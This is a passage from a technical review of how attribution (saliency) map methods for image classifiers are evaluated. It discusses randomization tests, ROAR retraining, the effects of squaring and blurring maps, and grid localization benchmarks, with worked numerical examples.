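Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the attributions. Entropy is low if most values fall into one bin and high if they spread evenly across bins. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should have higher entropy. Pure noise gets a score near zero because its entropy is about the same for both networks.

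The new score has a weakness of its own, which a map of eight pixels can show. The histogram has four equal bins between 0 and 1:

| Map | Values | Pixels per bin | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 |
| Random | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |
| Trained, squared | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.16, 0.16, 0.36, 1 | 6, 1, 0, 1 | 1.06 |
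| Random, squared | 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.16, 0.36, 0.49, 0.64, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 |

The score rises from 0.14 for the original maps to 0.65 for the squared ones, although squaring did not change how the method responds to the network. Efficient MPRT therefore protects against added noise but not against every cosmetic step. Researchers who use it should at least apply the same contrast to every method.

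The two versions of the test also produced different rankings. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. A random map usually ranked lower than it had in the original test, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below the random map by small margins. No method was consistently the best.

Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable each version was. They made small changes to the images or the network, which should not affect the scores and rankings, and large changes that should. They combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, Efficient MPRT was the most reliable in nine and Smooth MPRT in seven, so the original test never came first. However, all the reliability scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and several of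 the differences were smaller than the variation between repetitions.

Other studies have since used Efficient MPRT, including *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which evaluates explanations of satellite and aerial image classifiers. That study also measures whether a method gives different maps for different classes. It counts a low SSIM between the maps as good, so added noise would improve this score as well.

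### How the choice of comparison changes the answer

Recent papers still get contradictory results from different similarity measures. Zimmermann and Loho randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and tested SplitLRP, their own variant of LRP. The maps from before and after randomization had a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. They concluded that SplitLRP was fairly insensitive to those weights. A change of scale alone can produce such a gap. If every attribution shrinks to a quarter of its size, the pixels keep the same order, but the SSIM factor in the table above falls to about 0.47.

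*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which a built-in explanation seems to fail the test even though the regions it marks as most important changed. After complete randomization, only 10.9% of the most important tenth of the image was the same as before, close to the 10% expected by chance, yet the cosine similarity between the two maps was 0.963. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are positive and fairly even. For example, if the values of two unrelated maps typically differ from their average by 20%, their cosine similarity is about 0.96.

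The similarity between the maps of two different random networks is a better reference than zero. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) used this control for a weather-forecasting network, with five sets of random weights. The Integrated Gradients maps of the random networks resembled one another because these networks shared an architecture and an input. The trained network's map always resembled them less than they resembled each other. The maps also had almost no spatial similarity to the input data. These comparisons are better evidence that the maps depend on training than a single low correlation, because noise would make all the similarities equally low.

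*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps, not only the maps themselves. Methods such as the gradient and LRP trace the output back to the pixels along many paths through the network, and the map adds up the paths that end at each pixel. The paper measures the distance between the path distributions of the trained and randomized networks. Under cascading randomization, this distance rose at the first random layer and soon levelled off near its value for a fully random network. Yet some maps stayed similar, because adding up the paths hid much of the change. On one network, the paper's own basic method kept a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of all the methods. The paper accepts that this is still a failure of the map, and a reader who sees only the map cannot recover the hidden change.

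### What a failure and a pass establish

Failing the test is informative if the researcher has randomized the whole network, kept the signs, and chosen a task on which a trained network should behave differently from a random one. A map that still does not change cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network learned. This is the proper use of the test, and it requires only a yes or no answer. By that standard, all ten methods in Hedström and colleagues' study passed, including Guided Backpropagation, because all their maps changed to some degree.

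Passing the test establishes much less. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) introduces Ra-NEM, which trains a second network to mark the important parts of an image from the first network's internal activations. The similarity between its maps before and after randomization was 0.051. The paper presents this as evidence that the maps depend on how the model works and not on a shortcut such as outlining the object. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the low value, since Ra-NEM's maps were also the most stable when the input changed slightly. But the test does not rule out the shortcut, because a second network that had only learned to outline objects from those activations would also lose the outlines once the activations became random.

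Sarpong and Commey call both randomization tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with a network's weights and output the resulting speckle as its map. Any change to the weights or the training labels would produce a completely different pattern, so the program would pass both of the original tests. It would also pass Smooth MPRT, because adding noise to the image does not affect the pattern. Only Efficient MPRT would give it a poor score. The speckle explains nothing about the model, yet it would rank first or nearly first by SSIM.

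## Dropping the sign of an attribution

Speckle can pass a randomization test because the test does not check whether the highlighted pixels matter. ROAR (remove and retrain) checks this by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how well a newly trained network does without them. Dropping the minus signs from a map hid evidence in the randomization tests, but it improves the score in ROAR.

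Taking the absolute value of each attribution has the same effect on ROAR as squaring it, because both put the pixels in the same order. In *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019) describe such maps as order equivalent, meaning that any cut-off, such as the top 10%, selects the same pixels from each.

### How ROAR works

In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to compute a map for every image in ImageNet (1.28 million for training and 50,000 for testing). In each image, they replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour of the collection. They then trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A good map should lead to low accuracy, because the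 replaced pixels should be the ones the new network needs.

They trained five networks at each level, or 25 for every method, and did the same with two smaller collections, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on images full of blank pixels, so its accuracy might fall simply because such images are unfamiliar. A new network can learn to ignore the filler colour, although the shape of the removed region can still reveal information.

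The study used a random ranking and a Sobel edge map as controls, neither of which depends on the model. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent. Accuracy was about 76% without any removal.

| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed | Average of all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 68.7 |
| Sobel | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 70.6 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 70.7 |
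| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 | 71.6 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 71.4 |

With 90% of the pixels missing at random, a new network reached 63.53% accuracy. In an earlier version of the study, it reached 45.40% with 99% missing. At the 90% level, all three attribution methods did worse than both controls, the random ranking and the Sobel filter. At lower levels, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation sometimes beat the Sobel filter, but by less than one point. Only Guided Backpropagation beat the random ranking, and only at the 10% level. The gap was much wider on Birdsnap, where accuracy with 90% removed was 38.12% for the random ranking and 56.08% for the gradient.

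A faithful map can get a poor ROAR score. Suppose two features are exact copies of each other and the original model uses only one. A faithful map ranks that one first, but removing it does not lower the retrained model's accuracy, because that model can learn to use the copy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for very simple decision rules that ignore some of their inputs, and recommend recomputing the map after each retraining. They consider recomputing unnecessary for deep networks, where every feature can contribute. But the 63.53% figure shows how much of a photograph is redundant, so a retrained network may often be able to replace what the original one used.

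### What squaring changes

Squaring the maps before ranking helped all three methods. For Guided Backpropagation, it lowered accuracy at the 90% level by 8.43 points, to about 62%, roughly 1.6 points better than random. In the earlier version of the study, which averaged three training runs instead of five, squaring the gradient maps lowered accuracy from 67.76% to 62.31%, compared with 63.7% for the random ranking. Squaring therefore moved these methods from somewhat worse than random to slightly better.

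The remaining pixels help explain why. When a researcher removes 90% of the pixels in signed order, the remaining tenth have the most negative values. These pixels may have influenced the original network strongly, and the new network can learn from them because pixels that counted against a class also help to tell classes apart. In squared order, the remaining tenth have values closest to zero.

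The linear model with weights (3, −2, 1, 0) shows how the retraining test differs from an ordinary deletion test. The deletion test starts with all four inputs at 1, where the output is 2, and sets them to 0 one after another. In the retraining test, a new model must predict the old model's output from the remaining features. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, the share of the output's variance that the new model can explain is the sum of the remaining squared weights divided by 14.

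| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Variance explained after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Signed: features 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1, −2, −2, 0 | 36%, 29%, 29%, 0% |
| Squared: features 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1, 1, 0, 0 | 36%, 7%, 0%, 0% |

Lower values are better in both tests. In the deletion test, the outputs average −1.25 in signed order and 0 in squared order, so squaring worsens the score. No other order could beat the signed one here, because at every step it has removed the largest contributions. In the retraining test, squaring improves the score because it removes the second feature early. That feature lowers the output but is the second most useful for predicting it.

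ROAR does not reward squaring in itself, because squaring a map of random numbers leaves its ranking random and would not improve its score. A stricter control than random numbers would be a signed edge map, such as the Sobel filter's left-to-right sum $G_x$, which is positive where the image gets brighter and negative where it gets darker. If squaring improved this map's score too, part of the gain would come from the photographs rather than the network. Hooker and colleagues did not include such a control.

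The gain over random is also small, which suggests that even the size of a single gradient is a weak guide to which pixels are informative. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this by ranking pixels by the absolute value of the gradient, then training some networks on only the top-ranked pixels and others on only the bottom-ranked ones. If large gradients mark useful pixels, the accuracy of the first group minus that of the second should be positive. For a random ranking, this difference averages zero. For a small network trained on photographs of house numbers, the difference was positive at every level, but other ordinary networks could badly violate the expectation.

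Shah and colleagues made images that stacked a handwritten digit and a meaningless square pattern in random order. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, although only the digit determined the class. They attribute this to leakage between images, in which the gradient highlights the pattern in the top half of one image because the digit is in the top half of others. The gradients of networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their input highlighted only the digit. Dropping the sign cannot fix this kind of error, because the gradient also has large values in the meaningless half.

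### How much the sign of a gradient means

A better argument for dropping the sign is that a gradient's sign shows only how the class score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, which often does not show whether the pixel supports the class. For example, if the score depends on one pixel as $f(x)=3x-2x^2$, the gradient at full brightness, $x=1$, is −1. But turning the pixel black lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the pixel supports the class. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline correctly gives +1, and squaring that attribution would discard a meaningful sign.

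*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that the sign of the averaged gradient in Integrated Gradients can depend on how far the path extends from the image towards the baseline. In the paper's example, the average slope is −1 close to the image and +1 over the whole path. The paper concludes that a negative value is not necessarily evidence against the class, and recommends squared gradients.

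They support this with deletion scores on ImageNet, where lower is better. Squaring improved SmoothGrad from 0.179 to 0.157 and Integrated Gradients from 0.204 to 0.187. However, a minus sign in Mehrpanah and colleagues' formula reversed the signs of the unsquared maps before the pixels were ranked, which may be why these results seem to contradict the linear example. In the linear model, the reversed order removes the second feature first, giving outputs of 4, 4, 3 and 0, which average 2.75. Squaring would greatly improve on that as well. To show that squaring helps in a deletion test, they would need to compare it with the ordinary signed order.

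### Squaring before averaging

Hooker and colleagues obtained far larger gains from two methods that run the network again. SmoothGrad-Squared computes gradients for several noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, but squares each gradient before averaging. The original SmoothGrad paper did not describe the squaring, but the default open-source code did it. VarGrad instead takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. Let $g_j$ be the gradient at one pixel in copy $j$, and $\bar g$ its average over $n$ copies. Then

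$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j^2=\bar g^{\,2}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\bar g)^2 .$$

The left side is SmoothGrad-Squared. The first term on the right is an ordinary SmoothGrad map that someone squares afterwards, and the last term is VarGrad. Suppose pixel A has the gradients 3, −3, 3 and −3 in four copies, and pixel B has a gradient of 1 in all of them:

| Pixel | SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad, squared afterwards | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
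|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns depend on how the gradient varied between copies, so they cannot be calculated from the finished SmoothGrad map. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad are therefore not cosmetic transformations, unlike squaring a finished map.

The difference in ROAR is enormous. These are the accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed:

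| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Averaging without squaring did not help the gradient. In the earlier version of the study, averaging over 15 noisy copies raised the accuracy on ImageNet from 67.76% to 70.29%, where lower is better. The improvement therefore requires both averaging and squaring. Hooker and colleagues called the reason an open question.

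VarGrad scored about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared in these networks, even though it measures only how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the input. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every copy, so VarGrad gives every feature a value of zero, even those with large weights. The similar scores suggest that variance makes up most of the average squared gradient, and that ROAR gives high scores to maps of where the gradient varies most.

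SmoothGrad-Squared does less well on the reverse test, KAR (keep and retrain), in which the new network sees only the highest-ranked pixels, so a high accuracy is good. With 10% of each ImageNet image kept, the accuracy was 63.25% for SmoothGrad-Squared, 63.60% for the random ranking, 67.63% for the plain gradient and 70.38% for Integrated Gradients. On the other two collections, SmoothGrad-Squared beat the random ranking but not the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues give KAR less weight because it separates the methods less clearly. Even so, if SmoothGrad-Squared had found the most informative pixels, keeping them should have worked better than keeping random ones. A possible explanation is that its top pixels lie close together, so deleting them removes a whole region, while keeping them shows only a small part of the picture.

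A map can also score well in ROAR without being class-specific. Mundhenk and colleagues built one from the strength and variation of the activations at five stages of a ResNet-50, without specifying a class to explain. Over the five removal levels on ImageNet, accuracy averaged 46.2% for this map, 46.6% for Guided Backpropagation with squared averaging, and 42.3% for the gradient with squared averaging. A good ROAR score therefore does not show that a map explains why the network chose one class over another, since the map may only show what the network responds to in general.

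### The noise setting

Users of SmoothGrad-Squared must also choose how much noise to add, and this choice can change the ranking of the pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues analyse the effect by treating the class score as a sum of waves in the value of each pixel. As a pixel gets brighter, a slow wave changes gradually, while a fast one rises and falls many times.

Taking the gradient multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $2\pi\omega$, which makes the fast waves dominate. Averaging over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ weakens them again, because their upward and downward slopes cancel. For SmoothGrad, the combined weight of a wave is proportional to

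$$\omega\,e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2},$$

which is largest at $\omega=1/(2\pi\sigma)$. Engineers call this a band-pass filter, since it favours a middle range of frequencies. Doubling the noise halves the favoured frequency, so a different noise setting gives a map of different aspects of the network.

For SmoothGrad-Squared, Mehrpanah and colleagues derive a similar filter, $\omega^2e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}$, and conclude that two pixels can swap ranks when the noise changes. The conclusion is right, but this filter does not fit a method that squares first, because squared slopes are all positive and cannot cancel. For a single wave, $f(x)=\sin(2\pi\omega x)$, the average squared gradient around a point $x_0$ is

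$$2\pi^2\omega^2\Big(1+\cos(4\pi\omega x_0)\,e^{-8\pi^2\sigma^2\omega^2}\Big).$$

With very little noise, this is the squared slope at the point. As the noise grows, it approaches $2\pi^2\omega^2$, so fast waves keep their large weight.

Suppose pixel A lies on the steepest part of a slow wave ($\omega=1$), and pixel B at the top of a fast one ($\omega=3$), where the slope is zero. In units of $2\pi^2$, noise of 0.01 gives A a value of 1.99 and B a value of 0.62. Noise of 0.05 gives them 1.82 and 7.48, so B now ranks above A. Neither ranking is wrong, because one describes very small changes in brightness and the other describes larger ones. A paper that uses the method should therefore justify its noise setting by the size of change to be explained.

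Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest either using a formula to choose the noise level for each image or averaging the maps over many noise levels. Both make the choice less arbitrary, but their deletion scores on ImageNet (0.187 and 0.169) were somewhat worse than the 0.157 for the usual rule of thumb.

### Combining the colour channels

Squaring can affect localization scores even when a map is already unsigned. Osman, Arras and Samek (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, tested this on computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects. The dataset, later named CLEVR-XAI, pairs the scenes with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Only one object is relevant to each question, and the researchers know exactly which pixels it covers. Their network answered 98.2% of 39,761 questions correctly, and they scored the maps for those correct answers.

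Osman and colleagues used two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. Both scores required merging each pixel's red, green and blue attributions into one value, and they tried six rules for this. The table shows what each rule gives for three invented pixels, A (3, −3, 0), B (1, 1, 1) and C (−1, −2, 0), along with the average scores they found for Integrated Gradients.

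| Rule for merging the colours | A | B | C | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Sum of squares | 18 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Absolute value of the sum | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Sum, with negative results set to zero | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

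Leaving out the square root raises mass accuracy from 0.39 to 0.68. Rank accuracy stays at 0.52 because the pixels keep the same order, so the map is no better at distinguishing the object from the background. As in the earlier examples, squaring only increases the strongest pixels' share of the total, and for most questions those pixels were already on the object. If the strongest pixels are in the background, the score falls. For example, if one background pixel has a value of 3 and three object pixels each have a value of 1, squaring lowers the object's share from 0.50 to 0.25.

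The last two rows isolate the effect of the sign. Both rules sum over the colour channels, but one turns strongly negative sums into large positive values and the other sets them to zero. Keeping them as positive values raises rank accuracy from 0.34 to 0.47, which means many pixels on the relevant object had negative sums. Mass accuracy hardly changes. For LRP, the two rules gave identical scores, as expected from the version in the study, which passes on only positive contributions.

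The merging rule can change which method scores higher. When Osman and colleagues counted all the objects in the scene as relevant, LRP beat Integrated Gradients in mass accuracy by 0.84 to 0.78 if they merged by largest absolute value. If they merged by sum of squares, Integrated Gradients won by 0.97 to 0.90. In an extended version of the study, they chose the best settings, including the merging rule, separately for each method and each score. This prevents a poor choice from penalizing a method, but the results describe each method at its best rather than as people normally use it.

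The extended version also found that SmoothGrad and VarGrad were sensitive to noise. Both did best with 300 copies and a noise level of 0.05. With 100 or fewer copies and a noise level of 0.10 or more, they lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and were little better than the plain gradient. At their best settings, they reached 0.60 and 0.58, behind Integrated Gradients at 0.71 and LRP at 0.85.

Osman and colleagues see a contradiction with ROAR, where Integrated Gradients did worse than random, and suspect that retraining takes ROAR too far from the original model. But the two tests also measure different things. ROAR measures how much class information a new network loses when the pixels are removed, while CLEVR-XAI measures whether the attribution falls on the object the question is about.

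### Influence or evidence

If a method's signs are meaningful, a signed map can show which pixels count for a class and which count against it. Squaring the map removes that distinction and shows only how much influence each pixel has. Whether squaring is an improvement depends on what the reader wants to know.

Someone checking whether a network relies on a watermark in the corner of its training photographs needs only the size of the watermark's influence, because the watermark is a problem whether it raises or lowers the score. Someone who wants to know why the network chose "panda" over "busby" also needs the sign, because a pixel that counted against "panda" is not a reason for that answer. Squaring the map makes pixels that counted against "panda" look the same as pixels that counted for it.

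The ROAR gains from squaring a single map are therefore modest evidence that the new ranking estimates influence better, but not that the map better shows what supports the prediction. For the linear model, the deletion test shows that squaring made the map worse at this. The rise in mass accuracy from 0.39 to 0.68 is not evidence of either improvement, since the ranking did not change.

Researchers who use squared values can avoid the confusion by describing them as influence and also publishing the signed map, since readers cannot recover the signs from the squared values.

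## Blurring an attribution map

Squaring an attribution map removes the signs of its values. The effect of blurring depends on those signs, because nearby positive and negative values cancel out when a filter averages them. On a localization test made of image grids, this cancellation raised Integrated Gradients' score from little better than chance to higher than Grad-CAM's.

### The grid test

Rao and colleagues arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The network processes the whole grid, and an attribution method explains the score of one of the four classes. Most of the positive attribution should then fall on the photograph of that class. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, the score for photograph $x_i$ is

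$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)} .$$

A perfect map scores 1 and an evenly spread one scores 0.25. Negative values don't count at all.

The test covered 500 grids and two networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did badly, with positive attribution nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did well at the final convolutional layer, but its task is easier there because it explains only the last step of the computation. Integrated Gradients did about as well when it explained only that step.

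Rao and colleagues then blurred the finished maps with a Gaussian filter $K$ pixels wide, with a standard deviation of $K/4$, trying widths from 9 to 257 pixels. The largest filter is wider than a whole photograph in the grid, which is 224 pixels wide. On VGG11, wider filters gave better scores, and at 257 pixels the blurred Integrated Gradients maps beat final-layer Grad-CAM. Except for gradient times input on ResNet-18, a blur of 129 pixels also beat SmoothGrad, which computed 15 maps per image.

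The blurred maps also came to succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's localization scores and those of final-layer Grad-CAM:

| Filter width | None | 9 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
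| Gradient times input, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

These numbers compare the methods' scores rather than their maps, so two methods could agree closely and still highlight different parts of a photograph. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients agreed most with Grad-CAM at a width of 129 pixels but localized best at 257. The last increase in width raised its localization score but moved its results away from Grad-CAM's.

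Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, repeated the experiment on deeper networks. The correlation for Integrated Gradients rose from 0.30 to 0.78 on VGG19, but only from 0.16 to 0.48 on ResNet-152.

### How cancellation raises the score

Suppose a map has four values, (1.6, 0.4, 0.5, −0.5), and the first two belong to the correct photograph. The positive values add up to 2.5, of which 2.0, or 80%, is in the correct photograph. Replacing each pair of neighbours with its average gives (1, 1, 0, 0), and the share rises to 100%. This happens because the averaging cancels the misplaced 0.5 against the −0.5 beside it before the score discards negative values.

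The blur can't do this for a map without such a signal. The map (0.6, −0.4, 0.5, −0.3) has 55% of its positive attribution in the first two cells. Averaging the first two cells and the last two gives 0.1 everywhere, and the share falls to 50%.

Cancellation also requires blurring before taking absolute values. In the reverse order, taking absolute values turns the first map into (1.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), and its share is 67% both before and after averaging.

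In a real map, the signal may be very weak compared with the variation from pixel to pixel. If the attributions in a region follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their average positive part is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s)+s\,\varphi(m/s),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Take $s=1$, with a mean of 0.1 in the right photograph and −0.1 in the other three. The right photograph's share is then only about 0.30, because the variation produces nearly as many positive values everywhere else. Averaging 100 independent pixels reduces $s$ to 0.1 and raises the share to 0.81. With 900 pixels it is above 0.99. Attributions of neighbouring pixels are not independent, so a real map would need a wider filter.

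The grid test has a built-in control for this gain because the researchers explained all four classes of every grid. An edge detector produces the same map for each class, so its four scores add up to 1 and average exactly 0.25. Blurring the edge map changes the four scores but not their average. The gain for Integrated Gradients therefore can't come from the blur alone, and its maps must already have contained information about which photograph supported which class.

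The comparison with Grad-CAM is less convincing. Grad-CAM already sets negative values to zero, so a later blur has nothing to cancel and can only spread the map out. The score also favours some other methods for a similar reason. LRP did well at every layer, and Rao and colleagues think this is because the version they used passes back mainly positive contributions.

A fairer test would add up the signed attributions over each photograph and only then discard negative totals. The first toy map has totals of 2 and 0, so it would score 100% without any blur. Positive and negative attributions would cancel as part of the scoring, so every signed map would benefit equally.

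### The case for local sums

Rao and colleagues defend the blur as a summary of what units with small receptive fields compute. The defence relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear, which means that around any given image the network behaves like a linear model with a constant term:

$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}+b .$$

The terms in the sum are the gradient-times-input attributions. A Gaussian blur approximates such a sum for the patch that one unit responds to.

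On this view, a blurred value estimates the net contribution of a neighbourhood instead of a single pixel. In one example, a dog and a wolf appear in the same grid. Gradient times input highlighted both animals in the explanation for the dog's class, but after a blur of 129 pixels only the dog still had positive attribution.

The argument fails if the constant terms matter, and results on ResNet-18 suggest that they often do. Blurring gradient times input maps did not systematically raise scores on that network. Unlike VGG11, ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, a type of layer that centres and rescales the signals passing through it. When Rao and colleagues tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, the gain disappeared there too.

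They say centring causes this because it makes the sign of a signal nearly arbitrary and moves the evidence for or against a class into the constant terms. Suppose a signal is 4 on the object and 2 on the background. Batch normalization subtracts the average of 3, which leaves 1 and −1, so the object counts for the class and the background counts against it. Gradient times input omits the −3 because it is a constant, and returns 4 and 2. The object now gets 67% of the positive attribution instead of 100%, and blurring the map cannot restore the missing −3.

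Integrated Gradients did improve on ResNet-18. A likely reason is completeness, which means that its attributions add up to the difference between two outputs of the network and so omit no constant term.

### DiFull, where some attributions must be wrong

The grid test assumes that a network uses only the right photograph, which isn't always true. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the score for one breed may depend on features of the other dog. A faithful map would then highlight both dogs and lose points.

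Rao and colleagues designed DiFull ("fully disconnected") to rule this out. They pass each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and then through its own copy of the final classification layers. The class score for one photograph then cannot depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is an error. Two opposite corners contain different images of the same class, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

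Gradient-based methods get nearly perfect scores on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Final-layer Grad-CAM does worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid. It gives each feature map one weight for the entire grid, so it highlights both images of the repeated class even though only one of them affects the score.

Blurring slightly lowers scores on DiFull because some attribution leaks across the borders between photographs. If positive attribution covered one photograph evenly, a 129-pixel filter would push about 10% of it into the neighbouring photographs, and a 257-pixel filter about 20%. Less would leak from an object in the middle of the photograph. Even after the blur, Integrated Gradients did much better on DiFull than Grad-CAM, so the leak does little harm to the score. It is still clearly an error, because the blurred map assigns importance to pixels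 that have none.

Neither test measures where the attribution falls within a photograph, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A blur can remove all the detail inside the correct photograph without lowering the score. Both tests therefore favour wide filters more than a test with small targets would.

### Is the fine grain noise?

Calling a blur "denoising" assumes that the fine grain of a gradient map is noise, and researchers disagree about this.

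Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, trace much of the grain to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position and none to its neighbours, which produces a checkerboard pattern. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar pattern, and the grain diminished when they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling. At least part of the grain therefore comes from the architecture and does not reflect what the network learned.

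Another test measured how well the gradient predicts the output when the input changes. Filtering out the gradient's fine grain barely increased the prediction error, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros, random numbers or a shuffled copy clearly increased it. So the filter kept most of the gradient's ability to predict the output.

FORGrad filters out detail finer than a cut-off, and it consistently improved the difference between insertion and deletion scores. That gain is hard to interpret, partly because FORGrad sets the cut-off for each network and attribution method by maximizing the same score on training images. The setting is therefore fitted to the score, though not to the test images. Filtering also gathers the top-ranked pixels into patches, and deleting a patch hides more of an object than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. The right control is a filtered map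 of random numbers, because it would have the same advantage.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, take the opposite view. They argue that ReLU networks respond sharply to fine detail, sometimes to individual pixels, and that a grainy gradient reports this correctly. To test the idea, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the ReLU bends at zero. They summarized the grain of each gradient map by its expected frequency,

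$$\text{EF}=\int \omega\,S(\omega)\,d\omega ,$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the strength of the pattern at spatial frequency $\omega$. On three collections of images, a sharper bend gave a higher expected frequency. Networks with a softer bend had smoother gradients without any post-processing.

This is good evidence that the grain is a real property of the network, but weaker evidence that smoothing makes an explanation less faithful. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the loss of faithfulness as the change in expected frequency between the original and smoothed explanations, so any effective smoothing counts as a loss by definition.

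Both sides can be right, because the grain in a gradient map can be accurate for tiny changes to the pixels but misleading for larger ones. Suppose the four pixels in a max-pooling window have the values 0.52, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49, and the gradient arriving from the layer above is 1. The exact gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is correct for changes smaller than 0.01. If each pixel varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, any of the four can become the largest, and the average gradient for each is between 0.20 and 0.30. A blurred map of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) is much closer to these averages than the exact gradient is.

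### Smoothing across inputs instead of pixels

People sometimes cite a theorem by Yeh and colleagues as support for smoothing in general. It concerns a different operation:

$$\Phi_k(f,x)=\int \Phi(f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

Here $\Phi(f,z)$ is the explanation at a nearby input $z$, and the kernel $k$ sets that explanation's weight. The formula averages each pixel's attribution over many inputs, whereas a blur averages neighbouring pixels of one finished map. Yeh and colleagues' experiments used SmoothGrad, which isn't cosmetic, with 200 nearby inputs for each image.

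They proved that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is never higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanations nearby. For infidelity, the bound is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k,x)\;\le\;\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int \text{INFD}(\Phi,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz .$$

$C_1$ is small if the model's response to a change varies little across nearby inputs, relative to the errors in the explanations. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors have different signs at different inputs and so cancel out. With $C_1=0.01$ and $C_2=0.4$, for instance, smoothing at least halves the average infidelity. The published theorem requires $C_1\le 1/\sqrt2$, but the bound needs $C_1<1/4$ for the fraction to be positive. The bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood average only if $C_2$ is also smaller than $1-2\sqrt{C_1}$.

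In the experiments, the size of the benefit varied widely. Lower is better for both measures:

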